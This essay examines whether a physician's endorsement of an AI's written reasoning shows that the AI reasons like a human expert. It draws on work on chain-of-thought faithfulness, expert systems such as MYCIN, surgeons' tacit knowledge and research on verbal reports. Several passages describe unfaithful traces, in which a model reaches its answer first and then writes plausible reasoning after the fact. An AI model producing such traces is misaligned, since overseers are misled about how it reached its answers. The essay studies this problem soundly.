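# Expert endorsement as evidence that an AI reasons the way humans do

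## What an expert's endorsement is meant to show

Expert endorsement is sometimes taken as evidence that an AI reasons as a human expert does. The AI gives an answer with written reasoning, and a person who does the same work for a living reads that reasoning and states that it matches how they reason themselves. The conclusion that the AI reasons like an expert may be right, but it depends on several assumptions about the expert, the AI and the cases, most of which are easy to overlook.

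Suppose a language model is given the case of an 80-year-old woman who broke her hip in a fall and had a prosthesis fitted the next day. Shortly after the operation, she suddenly became short of breath. She is drowsy and bluish, with a temperature of 38.6 °C, a pulse of 135, a blood oxygen reading of 81 percent, and petechiae (pinpoint spots of bleeding under the skin) on her chest. The model writes that the patient is short of breath after surgery on a long bone. It lists a differential diagnosis, meaning the conditions that could explain the picture: pulmonary embolism, fat embolism (fat from the bone marrow entering the bloodstream and blocking small vessels), heart attack, blood loss, anaphylaxis or a drug reaction. It adds that the petechiae make fat embolism more likely, and it settles on that diagnosis. A physician reads the text and says, "That is how I would think."

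The physician's remark is invented, but the patient and the reasoning come from *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took the patient from a set of questions based on the US medical licensing exam and wrote the reasoning themselves, as a worked example for GPT-4 to imitate on other patients. So the passage shows what the researchers wanted a model's reasoning to look like. They wrote five such passages about this woman, one for each style of reasoning they wanted to try, and all five conclude that she has fat embolism.

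| Style of reasoning | What the passage cites, in order |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step | Hip surgery; petechiae; new need for oxygen |
| Differential diagnosis | Breathlessness after long-bone surgery; six candidate conditions; petechiae |
| Intuitive | Petechiae; altered mental state; breathlessness; recent surgery |
| Analytic | Surgery disturbs the marrow; fat inflames capillaries, hence petechiae; fat blocks vessels in the brain, hence confusion; fat blocks arteries in the lungs, hence breathlessness |
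| Bayesian | Starting probability of 0.05%; petechiae raise it to 5%; altered mental state to 10%; recent surgery to 60% |

A physician could plausibly say "that is how I would think" about several of these.

### Rules, traces and what a reader can see in them

People were comparing machine reasoning with expert reasoning long before language models existed. An expert system is a program that solves problems that ordinarily call for a human expert. Its builders usually get the knowledge it uses from such an expert, a process they call knowledge acquisition. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes a common design, with the medical program MYCIN as its example. A set of rules pairs situations with actions. A database holds general facts about the field, the facts of the present case and the program's conclusions so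 far. An interpreter decides which rules to try, checks whether each rule's situation holds, and carries out the action if it does. For the hip patient, a rule might be: if the patient has just had surgery on a long bone and now has petechiae, treat fat embolism as likely.

Such a program kept a record of the rules it used during a consultation, so it could show a user how it had reached a conclusion by printing those rules or English versions of them. If the record was accurate, a physician could be confident that the printed rules had produced the answer, even if she thought they were poor rules.

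With a language model she has no such assurance. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a text, piece by piece. Nobody writes its rules, and they can't be printed out. Many models do offer a trace, also called a chain of thought, which is text the model writes on the way to its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) explains that a model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computing in one pass through its network. By writing down partial results and reading them back, it can carry out calculations that don't fit in one pass. But the written steps need not be the ones that determine the answer. A model might have settled on fat embolism before writing a word, and then written a differential diagnosis because the prompt asked for one.

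A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer, and plausible if a reader finds it sensible. Nwadike and colleagues add a third property, validity, which means that the steps are correct by the rules of the field and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A trace can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the model met this exam question during training and simply remembers the answer. Its six-item differential would then be plausible and valid but unfaithful. A faithful trace would include the remembered question, and no physician would recognise her own thinking in it. A physician who says "That is how I would think" may be judging the medicine sound, which is a judgement of validity, or making a claim about how the model works. Only the second meaning concerns us here, though a busy reviewer may not separate the two.

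Good performance does not settle whether a model's reasoning trace faithfully shows how it reached its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that Apple researchers called the reasoning of models that write such traces an illusion. Such models then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. These systems can clearly solve hard problems, but how to interpret the text they write along the way is still in dispute.

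### Four claims in one sentence

Even if the physician does mean something about how the model works, she could be supporting any of four claims.

The expert may mean that she would give the same answer. That is worth knowing, but anyone could establish it by comparing her diagnosis with the AI's, without reading the reasoning trace.

The expert may mean that the model relies on the same considerations she does, so that recent surgery and petechiae lead it towards a diagnosis of fat embolism, as they would lead her. If so, deleting the petechiae from the case should make both her and the model less confident in that diagnosis.

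A stronger claim is that the model takes the same steps in the same order. In the differential-diagnosis passage, the surgery comes first and helps generate the candidate diagnoses, and the petechiae then narrow them to one. The Bayesian passage uses the same two facts but starts with the petechiae and ends with the surgery. Whether the two passages describe the same way of thinking depends on whether order matters to the person asking.

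Finally, she may mean that she and the model carry out the steps by the same underlying mechanism. This is physically false, since she has a brain and the model runs on chips. A looser version might be true, for instance that both recognise the illness by its likeness to earlier cases, but a paragraph about embolism contains almost no evidence either way. A shared mechanism also would not guarantee shared conclusions, since two physicians have the same kind of brain and still disagree about patients.

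Endorsements are usually meant to establish process alignment, which means that an AI reaches its answers by the same considerations and steps as a human expert, at a stated level of detail. This property covers the two middle claims. Philosophers of cognitive science worked out decades ago why the level of detail needs to be stated.

Jerry Fodor's *Psychological Explanation* (1968) is usually cited for the distinction between weak and strong equivalence, which Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974) debated in print. In his 1998 class notes, *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn explains that a theory is weakly equivalent to a person if it accounts only for that person's observed inputs and outputs. Strong equivalence is the claim that the theory also gives the method by which the person gets from one to the other. Agreement on the diagnosis is weak equivalence, at least for this patient. Agreement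 on the steps is roughly what strong equivalence requires, and agreement on considerations lies in between.

*Analogy and Functional Equivalence*, a draft book chapter from 1973, illustrates the difference with three short programs that reverse a list, turning A B C D into D C B A. Someone who saw only the results could not tell the programs apart. The first goes through the list and puts each letter at the front of a new list. The second measures the length of the list, then works out which letter belongs in each position. The third takes the first letter off the old list, puts it at the front of the new one, and calls itself on what remains.

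Whether two of the three programs work in the same way depends on the level of detail. The chapter groups the first two because both use a loop and the third does not. But in the first and third, the new list reads A, then B A, then C B A, while in the second it reads D, then D C, then D C B. By that standard, the first and third belong together. Neither grouping is wrong, so "it reasons the way I do" has no definite truth value until the speaker has chosen a level of detail.

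Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, gives a stricter definition. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs and their intermediate states also correspond. Each state S in one procedure has exactly one counterpart f(S) in the other, and whenever the first would move from S₁ to S₂, the second would move from f(S₁) to f(S₂). He also points out that if any procedure can produce a given set of outputs, indefinitely many can. Matching outputs therefore leave a great many possible procedures, and only evidence about the intermediate states can narrow them down.

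A trace is itself output from the model, even though it looks like exactly that evidence. A physician who compares it with what she would have written is therefore comparing two texts. The 1973 chapter dealt with a closely related problem, a program that produced conversation like that of paranoid patients. It concluded that tests of whether people can tell program and patient apart "provide evidence only for weak equivalence". The same holds for a physician and a trace, unless there is some further reason to think that the text records the intermediate states.

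### Why anyone would want a human-like process

If the answers are right, it is fair to ask why the route matters. One reason is that no one can check all the answers in advance. Buller discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan that shows the difficulty. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 5 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An observer would naturally guess that it returns whatever it receives. Given 6, it returns 126, because it is calculating

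(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n,

and the long product is zero for every number from 1 to 5. A person who knew the formula would have expected the jump. In the same way, if a model really weighs surgery and petechiae as physicians do, then what is already known about physicians, including where they go wrong, is some guide to what the model will do with a patient nobody has tried it on.

The example also shows that predicting new answers does not require a match in every step. Flanagan imagines that the computer might end its calculation by adding 2n − n instead of n, which changes the steps but gives the same answer for every input. It would be enough for the model to rely on the same considerations in the same way.

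Correction is another reason. Scott and colleagues valued explanations partly because they let an expert check a program's reasoning and find rules that needed refining or adding. Nwadike and colleagues make a modern version of this argument, that a final answer does little to show why a model failed because quite different processes can produce the same answer. This is a good argument for being able to see the process but a weaker one for the process being human, since a programmer can repair a strange rule as long as it is legible. If a trace is unfaithful, repairing the step that looks wrong may not fix the cause of the error.

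An expert's endorsement may also be meant to show that users will accept a program. Scott and colleagues opened their paper by saying that experts, and non-experts who seek a program's advice, are more likely to accept it if it can explain its actions. This is a more careful claim than the hope people often attribute to early work on expert systems, that a program which modelled an expert would persuade experts to accept it. Scott and colleagues also said that a consultation program need not imitate human reasoning, as long as it uses the same or similar knowledge as the expert and reaches the same answer. In the terms used above, they wanted agreement on answers and, more or less, on considerations, but did not require it on steps.

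Other researchers did want expert systems to follow the steps of human reasoning. Slatter's 1984 *Cognitive Emulation in Expert System Design* reviewed the case for and against cognitive emulation, the strategy of modelling an expert system on human thinking. He noted that the best-known systems, including MYCIN, had been built with little or no intention of doing this. His arguments in favour were partly practical. Expert systems already ran on knowledge from experts, so some resemblance was hard to avoid. An expert's opinion was often the only standard for judging a system, and copying the expert's process seemed a sensible way to meet it. MYCIN had succeeded technically, but its intended users did not take it up in daily practice, and a more intelligible system might do better. Slatter cites Donald Michie's proposal that expert systems should have a "human window", meaning concepts and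 inferences that a user can understand and carry out.

However, human thinking has faults, and a faithful copy would reproduce them. People forget, struggle with negation and probability, and can hold only a little in mind at once. Slatter did not think this decisive, because people also have shortcuts that make up for some of their limits. He gave more weight to the objection that a system modelled purely on an expert, weaknesses included, could hardly improve on that expert. Rules that a program derived from examples had already diagnosed soybean diseases better than rules from a human specialist. Experts also reason differently from one another, and Slatter doubted that anyone could meaningfully average their thinking. This complicates endorsement too, because a model that matches one physician's reasoning may for that reason fail to match a colleague's.

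Emulation also conflicted with ordinary engineering. Slatter examined twelve typical features of expert systems and found many implausible as accounts of human thought. For example, the programs had unlimited working memory and required complete matches, whereas people cope with missing information. Builders made these choices for reasons such as efficiency and correctness. Some recommended letting the program use whatever internal form was most efficient and translating to and from a more natural one only for the users' benefit. Users of such a system would, by design, read something human-like while the program did something else.

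Slatter rejected both extremes and recommended emulation only for selected purposes, mainly where formal methods failed and psychologists understood the process. Shadbolt was more doubtful in *Building Expert Systems*, his 1987 review of Slatter's book on the subject. He questioned whether human experts are reliable and transparent enough to be worth copying in machines, and he thought the findings of psychology were too limited to guide design. He also saw circular reasoning in the case for emulation, because many of the psychological theories meant to justify the design of AI programs had themselves come from AI.

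Slatter's argument from performance has held up worst, because language models now do expert-level work although no one built an expert's procedure into them. The arguments from prediction and correction have held up better, but they support a more limited demand than "the AI should think like a physician". Someone who only needs correct diagnoses should measure how often the diagnoses are correct. An expert's endorsement becomes relevant when the reasoning process itself matters, and even a true endorsement wouldn't show that the physician's way of thinking is worth copying.

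### What the inference assumes

To get from "that is how I would think" to "the model reasons as this physician does", four premises have to hold:

1. The physician knows how she reasons.
2. The trace shows how the model reasoned.
3. The physician can tell a match from a mismatch.
4. The cases she reviewed represent the cases that matter.

An expert's endorsement of a model's reasoning trace is evidence that the model reasons as humans do only if several assumptions all hold, including that the expert understands her own reasoning and that the trace is faithful to the model's. A physician with perfect insight into her own mind who reads an unfaithful trace learns nothing about the model, only about the text.

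Even the premise that seems safest, that the expert knows how she reasons, can be false. She compares the trace with her belief about her reasoning, and that belief can be wrong. According to Pylyshyn, one of the major discoveries of twentieth-century cognitive science is that people cannot consciously inspect most of what goes on when they act intelligently. He warns that when people report on their thinking, they sometimes report what they think they were doing. Slatter found similar results in the research on experts, whose explanations may come from a textbook model of the problem or from rationalising after the event. The analytic passage about the hip patient could be an example. It explains very well why fat in the blood causes confusion and breathlessness, but it may be a poor description of how a physician arrives at the diagnosis in a few seconds at the bedside.

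The premise that AI researchers have examined most is that the trace shows how the model reasoned. As recently as November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warned that chain-of-thought text may not faithfully reflect a model's underlying reasoning. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Barez and colleagues that divides faithfulness into procedural soundness, causal relevance and completeness, and finds that current methods often fall short on all three. In the hip patient's case, causal relevance means that the petechiae influenced the model's answer, and completeness means that the trace leaves out nothing else that did. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier experiments found that the influence of the written reasoning on the answer varies substantially from task to task, so a model whose traces are faithful in arithmetic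 may write unfaithful ones about embolism.

Savage and colleagues found that GPT-4 was no more accurate when the prompt told it to reason like a diagnostician, and they offered three possible explanations. The model's mechanisms might be inherently different from a clinician's, it might have been explaining itself after the fact in the format the prompt requested, or it might already have been as accurate as the case descriptions allowed. If either of the first two is right, a physician could endorse the model's written reasoning in good faith and be wrong about how it reached its diagnosis. The researchers had also shown GPT-4 examples of clinical reasoning and told it to produce more, so a physician who finds the result familiar is partly recognising the examples.

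Even if the trace is faithful and the physician knows how she reasons, she still has to notice when the trace differs from her own reasoning. Psychologists say a test has face validity when it looks right to those who inspect it. A trace can also look right for reasons that have little to do with how anyone reasons, such as reaching the correct diagnosis or using the profession's vocabulary. The five passages about the hip patient can be used to check whether she notices differences in reasoning, because they cite different things in different orders and one consists largely of probabilities. If she would say "that is how I would think" about all five, her saying it about one does little to show which of the five ways of reasoning is hers, or whether the model shares it.

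The remaining premise concerns the choice of cases, and Pylyshyn gives a good example of how it fails. He imagines a box that emits single and double electrical spikes. When the two occur together, the double spike nearly always comes first, and the order reverses only after a particular pair of long-short signals. An observer could watch for a long time, find no other exceptions, and write a computer model that reproduced the pattern exactly. That model would explain almost nothing about how the box works. The box transmits English words in Morse code, where a double spike is i, a single spike is e, and the long-short pair is c, so the observer has rediscovered the rule "i before e, except after c". If the box sent German or French, the pattern would disappear.

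The hip patient comes from an exam question, whose writer gave it a single best answer and included the petechiae that point to it. A model may reason from the surgery to the candidate diagnoses to the decisive clue because it diagnoses as physicians do, or because exam questions are structured that way. Both explanations predict the same reasoning on every question in the bank. Their predictions differ for a patient who has no petechiae, or whose notes omit the operation, and a physician who has read only the model's answers to exam questions has not seen how it reasons about such patients.

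## What experts leave out when they describe their work

Building expert systems was a long practical test of the first of these premises, that the physician knows how she reasons. The builders needed experts to explain how they worked so that a programmer could turn the explanation into rules. If experts could have explained this fully, building a program would have involved little more than writing down what they said.

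Putting an expert's knowledge into a program took a specialist, the knowledge engineer, whose work Feigenbaum (1977) described as an art in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*. *Knowledge Engineering*, which draws on experience with an early program, DENDRAL, describes a dialogue in which the engineer and the expert name the relevant concepts and spell out how they relate. The engineer has to learn enough of the subject to ask sensible questions. The engineer then drafts rules, runs the program on cases, shows the expert the results and revises whatever the expert objects to.

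A physician might begin, for example, by saying that petechiae in a patient with meningitis point to the bacterium *Neisseria*. The program would then attribute a leukaemia patient's petechiae to *Neisseria*, and the physician would object that leukaemia can cause them by itself. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, by Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, gives that program's rule, which applies only if the patient does not have leukaemia.

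Assembling a set of rules in this way could take several person-years. Writers on expert systems called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck in building them, usually citing Feigenbaum. Some of the delay arose because experts often knew nothing about programming and programmers had to learn the experts' field. But experts' accounts of their own methods were also a doubtful source. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of knowledge acquisition methods, found that builders tended to overvalue textbooks and the methods experts claimed to use.

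### Why practice hides the steps

Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses in skilled work but cannot fully put into words. The best-known statement of the idea is the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples was recognising a face. Almost anyone can pick out a friend in a crowd without being able to say which features made the difference.

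People can't explain how they recognize faces, which is unsurprising because nobody learns to do it from instructions. It is more puzzling that experts can't fully explain their professional skills, because a teacher once put many of the steps into words. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, give the usual explanation. A beginner works from declarative knowledge, meaning facts she can hold in mind and state. Years of practice turn this into procedural knowledge, or knowledge of how to do the task. She can use it faster than conscious thought and largely without awareness, and the separate steps blend together. As an expert, she leaves steps out of her description because she no longer has conscious access to them.

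Asking experts to be thorough would test this explanation. If they omit steps only because they are hurried or want to spare the listener, the request should lead them to include the steps, but if practice has left them unable to recall the steps, it should help much less.

### How much surgeons leave out

Surgery is a good field for measuring the gap because surgeons regularly explain procedures to trainees. Sullivan and her colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible scope. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think out loud and describe every step and decision as thoroughly as they could. Afterwards, they asked the surgeons to describe the procedure again and add anything they might have missed.

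The researchers then used cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what knowledge and decisions a task requires. Here, a researcher who had reviewed the film held structured interviews, asking each surgeon probing questions about the decisions behind each part of the procedure. From the interviews the researchers drew up a checklist of 26 steps and another of 16 decision points, though parts of the paper give the second number as 14. The steps include passing the scope through the splenic flexure, a sharp bend in the bowel, and the decisions include how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm.

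The researchers compared these lists with what the surgeons had said while teaching. The most thorough surgeon mentioned 61 percent of the steps, explained how to carry out 50 percent, and described 43 percent of the decisions. Another explained how to carry out only 26 percent of the steps.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) repeated the exercise with a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Three surgeons taught it on film and then gave interviews. This time the researchers also interviewed three other surgeons to draw up the reference list, which had 46 steps. On average, the teachers left out 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions and between 3 and 4 of the 5 decisions.

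*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012), a third study, examined how trauma surgeons describe placing a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the main artery of the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, five described it with visual aids and surgical instruments to hand, and one, chosen at random, was interviewed using cognitive task analysis. An eleventh surgeon approved the account from that interview. The surgeons who described the procedure from memory left out nearly 70 percent of the necessary decisions.

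| Procedure | Steps not mentioned | Steps without an explanation of how to do them | Decisions omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy (3 surgeons) | 39–54% | 50–74% | 57–75% |
| Cricothyrotomy (3 surgeons, average) | 51% of actions, 71% of clinical knowledge | 87% of actions | 73% |
| Femoral artery shunt (10 surgeons in three groups) | – | – | Nearly 70% |

The agreement across the last column is striking, and decisions are the part of surgery most like diagnosis. But the samples are tiny. On the cricothyrotomy, a single decision changes a surgeon's score by 20 percentage points. The studies also share several researchers, and those on colonoscopy and cricothyrotomy come from the same university, so they are not fully independent.

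More fundamentally, nobody has a complete list of what a surgeon does. Sullivan and colleagues found no established standard for colonoscopy, so they relied on their own experts and a single analyst. They built their checklist from interviews with three surgeons, then used it to measure the same surgeons' teaching. An omission in these studies is therefore something a surgeon did not say but that at least one surgeon said when questioned.

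That could exaggerate the gap. The colonoscopy list includes obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, which a surgeon might leave out because they are obvious. It also includes a step labelled "optional", though it is meant to list only essential steps. And if surgeons differ in technique, a pooled list will count a surgeon as omitting steps that only others perform. But the list could also understate the gap, because it lacks anything that every surgeon failed to mention even in the interviews. The figures give a reasonable idea of how much experts leave unsaid, but not of how much they would be unable to describe if they tried.

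In the study of cricothyrotomy, each interview began with free recall, in which the surgeons described an average of 20 of the 46 steps. Questioning raised the average to 31, so they could report some of the steps they had first left out, though a third of the list was still missing. Some of the gain may also come from the questions themselves, because a surgeon asked about a decision may agree that she makes it even if she was not aware of it before.

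### MYCIN's rules as teaching material

Physicians and programmers had already run into the same gap in diagnosis. MYCIN gave good advice on infections using rules that came from physicians. When it asked a question, the user could type WHY to see the rule that would use the answer and what MYCIN could conclude from that rule.

Clancey therefore expected the rules to make good teaching material. He built a tutoring program, GUIDON, to pass them on to medical students, and was surprised at how little MYCIN's explanations could do for a student. One rule shows what was wrong. It applies if:

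1. the infection is meningitis;
2. the only evidence about the organism is circumstantial;
3. the meningitis is bacterial;
4. the patient is over 17; and
5. the patient is an alcoholic.

The rule then concludes that the cause may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae*, with a weight of 0.3, or *E. coli*, with a weight of 0.2.

A physician would probably accept this rule as sensible. But Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, analyzed a simplified version of it and found a good deal of medical thinking that it did not state. MYCIN checked the conditions from top to bottom, so it established that the patient had meningitis before testing whether the meningitis was bacterial, and only then considered particular bacteria. This diagnostic strategy of working from general to specific existed in MYCIN only as the order of the conditions, and nothing in the program even stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

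The age condition keeps the program from asking whether a small child drinks. It works because it comes before the condition about alcoholism, but nothing marks that order as important. The condition about circumstantial evidence reflects another unstated principle, about how to combine evidence. When a laboratory had found visible organisms, a companion rule still took alcoholism into account but gave it less weight. The people who wrote the rules had applied this principle in 40 separate pairs of rules.

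The rule also leaves out why alcoholism matters. Alcoholics are prone to breathe in secretions from the mouth and throat, where *Diplococcus* normally lives. The organism can then reach the lungs, and the blood can carry it from there to the membranes around the brain. Alcoholism also weakens the body's defences. A physician could explain this, but a student asking WHY would get only the rule back.

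Clancey says that the weights in rules of this kind generally mix two judgements, how strongly the evidence points to an organism and how important it is to consider that organism when choosing treatment. A reader who took a weight of 0.3 for a probability would misunderstand it.

The lack of strategy was most visible in the order of MYCIN's questions. In one consultation it asked about surgery, crowded housing, alcoholism, whether the infection had begun in hospital, ear infection, removal of the spleen and burns. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which was the order in which someone had entered them, so no plan determined the order of these questions. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, concluded that a uniform set of if-then rules was an inadequate way to represent what experts know. He also noted that people who had not written the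 rules found them hard to modify.

MYCIN's explanations accurately described what the program did, but they were a poor guide to how the physicians reasoned because the rules left out much of that reasoning.

### Steps that experts do not take

Clancey thought the physicians had not consciously taken the missing steps, whereas the surgeons seem to have taken theirs silently and skipped over them when describing their work. His example was the rule that a physician should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight, because the drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not. Other answers were so slow and tentative that they clearly did not describe steps the physicians consciously followed.

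According to Clancey, the steps between the child's age and the decision are the same for every child, so there is no need to go through them. The rule is a shortcut that works for ordinary patients. Physicians use causal stories mainly to make sense of something unusual, or to check a diagnosis they have already reached. Some of the stories they learn are false. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biological research had discredited this explanation, but it still helped them remember.

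A surgeon who forgets to say how she gets round a bend in the bowel has left out something she does. A physician who can't explain the tetracycline rule may apply it without thinking about bones or teeth, in which case the description omits nothing. A trace can therefore lack steps that an expert takes, and it can also include steps that she doesn't take, as the analytic passage about the hip patient may.

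The unused knowledge does matter in unusual cases. A physician who knows why the tetracycline rule exists also knows when to break it, for example when the infection might kill the child. Clancey also describes a meningitis outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, which patients would normally have caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. This time the wind had carried it to them. A human expert could fit this into her understanding of how infections spread, but MYCIN's rules could not handle it. This difference would not have shown up in ordinary cases.

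### Putting the strategy back

Clancey and Letsinger designed NEOMYCIN to supply what MYCIN lacked. Their records of experts working through the same cases confirmed that MYCIN did not organise or use its knowledge as a human expert does. In NEOMYCIN, they separated the kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules had mixed together. The new program had a classification of diseases, rules about causes, rules about which facts make others irrelevant, and a strategy for diagnosis that did not mention any particular disease. One rule of the strategy is that if two diseases under consideration differ in how they develop or spread, the program should ask a question that tells them apart.

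NEOMYCIN also had trigger rules, which made it consider a disease when a patient had certain symptoms. A stiff neck together with a headache, for example, made it consider meningitis. MYCIN didn't need these rules because its user had already decided that meningitis was a possibility, whereas NEOMYCIN started from complaints such as headache and fever and had to consider causes other than infection. So the physicians' rules for MYCIN had left out how to recognise that a patient might have meningitis, which is arguably the harder part of the job.

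In a sample case, the new program had to determine whether a patient had leukaemia. It first checked whether anything had weakened the patient's defences, then whether the immune system was suppressed, which led it to leukaemia. Clancey and Letsinger describe this as a model of how experts save effort by asking a broad question first.

The researchers inferred this strategy from records of experts solving cases, and they called this the most difficult part of the design. They also spent many hours with the people who originally wrote MYCIN's rules, trying to work out what each rule was for. Both are better evidence of the experts' strategy than an expert's general description of her methods. But the researchers derived their model from those records, so fitting them is not yet much of a test of whether the experts really reasoned this way.

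A more demanding check is whether the model can account for what an expert does on a case. In his later *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey explains that researchers could use a strategy like NEOMYCIN's as a grammar, parsing an expert's sequence of questions to show what purpose each one served in the diagnosis. But the same sequence could have several analyses, depending on what the researchers assumed the expert knew about medicine. Two physicians might both ask about travel, one to test a suspicion of *Coccidioides* and the other as a matter of routine. Buller's point about matching outputs applies here too, since the questions are outputs that more than one process could produce.

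By 1993 Clancey had also changed his mind about what the rules were. In the 1970s he had labelled his printed listing "What Mycin Knows". He now thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". The computer scientists had helped to formulate new concepts and causal models as they went along, although the team had imagined that it was moving finished knowledge out of experts' heads and into a program.

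His view of justifications changed in the same way. He had treated the causal story behind a rule as objective documentation of why the rule is correct. In 1993 he preferred to call it a design rationale, an account that helps people improve a model by recording what was wrong with the previous one. He wrote that "any number of rationalizations for or against a representation are possible" as circumstances change. If he is right, a physician who agrees with a rule and its justification has accepted a reasonable reconstruction, but not necessarily one that was in her head before the conversation began.

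### Other ways of asking

How much an expert leaves out depends partly on how someone asks. The 1988 review of first-generation systems concluded that each method had some value, that none was best everywhere, and that the choice should suit the field, the task, the expert and the engineer.

Ordinary interviews are the easiest to arrange, and they bring out a field's vocabulary and the general principles that experts teach. But the surgical studies suggest that they are bad at recovering decisions. Follow-up questions can also change how generally an expert describes the same knowledge. One of MYCIN's rules was a table linking five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid to different types of meningitis. An expert summed it up by saying that a value below 40 made him think of a virus, while a value above 100 made him think of bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. More generally, low protein meant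 an acute process and high protein a severe or long-lasting one. At the most general level, infection stimulates protein production. A trace could match any of these three expert descriptions.

When experts think aloud on a real case, they tie their reports to particular decisions and show the order in which they attend to things. They can still leave out whatever has become automatic. The colonoscopy surgeons thought aloud while they worked and did not mention most of the decisions, although they were also teaching and may have been choosing what to say. Having the instruments to hand seems to help. In the study by Clark and colleagues, surgeons who used them heavily gave more complete descriptions than surgeons who relied on memory.

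Another approach is cued recall, in which an interviewer asks specific questions about something the expert has just done. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists it among the common methods, along with observation and critical incident interviews, which ask for a detailed account of a difficult or unusual past case. Critical incident interviews are useful for learning when a physician would break the tetracycline rule, but they are a poor way to find out what she does on a normal morning. Knowing how the case turned out may also lead her to remember her handling of it as more orderly than it was.

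A contrived task relies less on what the expert says. An investigator might give a physician the hip patient's notes with the operation removed, or let her ask only three questions before making a diagnosis. Her questions and the changes in her diagnosis show which facts she depends on, including any she would never have mentioned. But she may not work in her usual way under such odd conditions.

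The more thorough methods take a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise, and their own study of a single procedure took about 30 hours. The interviewer's skill also matters, and it is hard to pass on. *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews* describes the knowledge of how to conduct such an interview as itself largely implicit. Its researchers had to study an expert interviewer's transcripts to find out what the interviewer was doing.

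### Reading a trace with the same steps missing

Someone who endorses a trace has usually had no such help. Imagine that a model describes a cricothyrotomy in exactly the 20 steps that a surgeon would list from memory. The description matches her own account, so she can honestly say that this is how she does it. Yet it omits 26 of the 46 steps on the researchers' list, including perhaps most of the decisions.

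An expert may recognise more of her own method in a trace than she could have written down herself, because reading is easier than recalling. A step on the page can remind the surgeon of something she does but would not have thought to mention, much as the interviewers' questions did. But she gets no such reminder of a step that is missing from the trace, so she is better at judging the steps that are there than at noticing what was left out.

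The physician reading about the hip patient is in the same position. She may have set aside a drug reaction because of the timing, or noticed how ill the woman looked, without realizing it. A trace that omits these things will still match her account of her own thinking, so she will endorse it whether the model considered them without writing them down or didn't consider them at all. The difference would appear only with a patient whose diagnosis depends on them.

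## When people's accounts of their own thinking can be trusted

An expert who leaves out a step when describing her thinking may still be right about the rest. People also give reasons that had little or nothing to do with what they did, usually without realising it. Such mistakes weaken an endorsement more than omissions do, because a physician who recognises her own reasoning in an AI's trace may never reason that way.

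Psychologists call a person's spoken or written account of their own thinking a verbal report. They have argued for decades about how far to trust such reports, and much of the disagreement is about how the answer depends on what people are asked and when.

### Reasons that made no difference

Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known case against trusting verbal reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They usually changed one thing in a situation, measured whether the change affected what people did, and then asked those people what had influenced them.

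In one experiment, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then did what looked like a separate task, naming the first example of a category that came to mind. Some of the pairs were meant to prompt particular answers; students who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, were expected to be more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the eight such prompts doubled the frequency of the intended answer, from 10 to 20 percent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs, but almost never mentioned one when asked why they had given an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

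In another experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

People also made the opposite mistake of citing influences that had no detectable effect. Students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Only some versions described the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86 percent of those who had read it said it made the passage more moving.

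These results are weaker evidence against self-reports than they first appear. If a prompt raises the share of people who give an answer from 10 to 20 percent, about half of those who give it would have done so anyway, and "my mother uses Tide" may be a good explanation for them. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that other influences may often have mattered more than the one they manipulated, and that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

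### Reports that an outsider could have given

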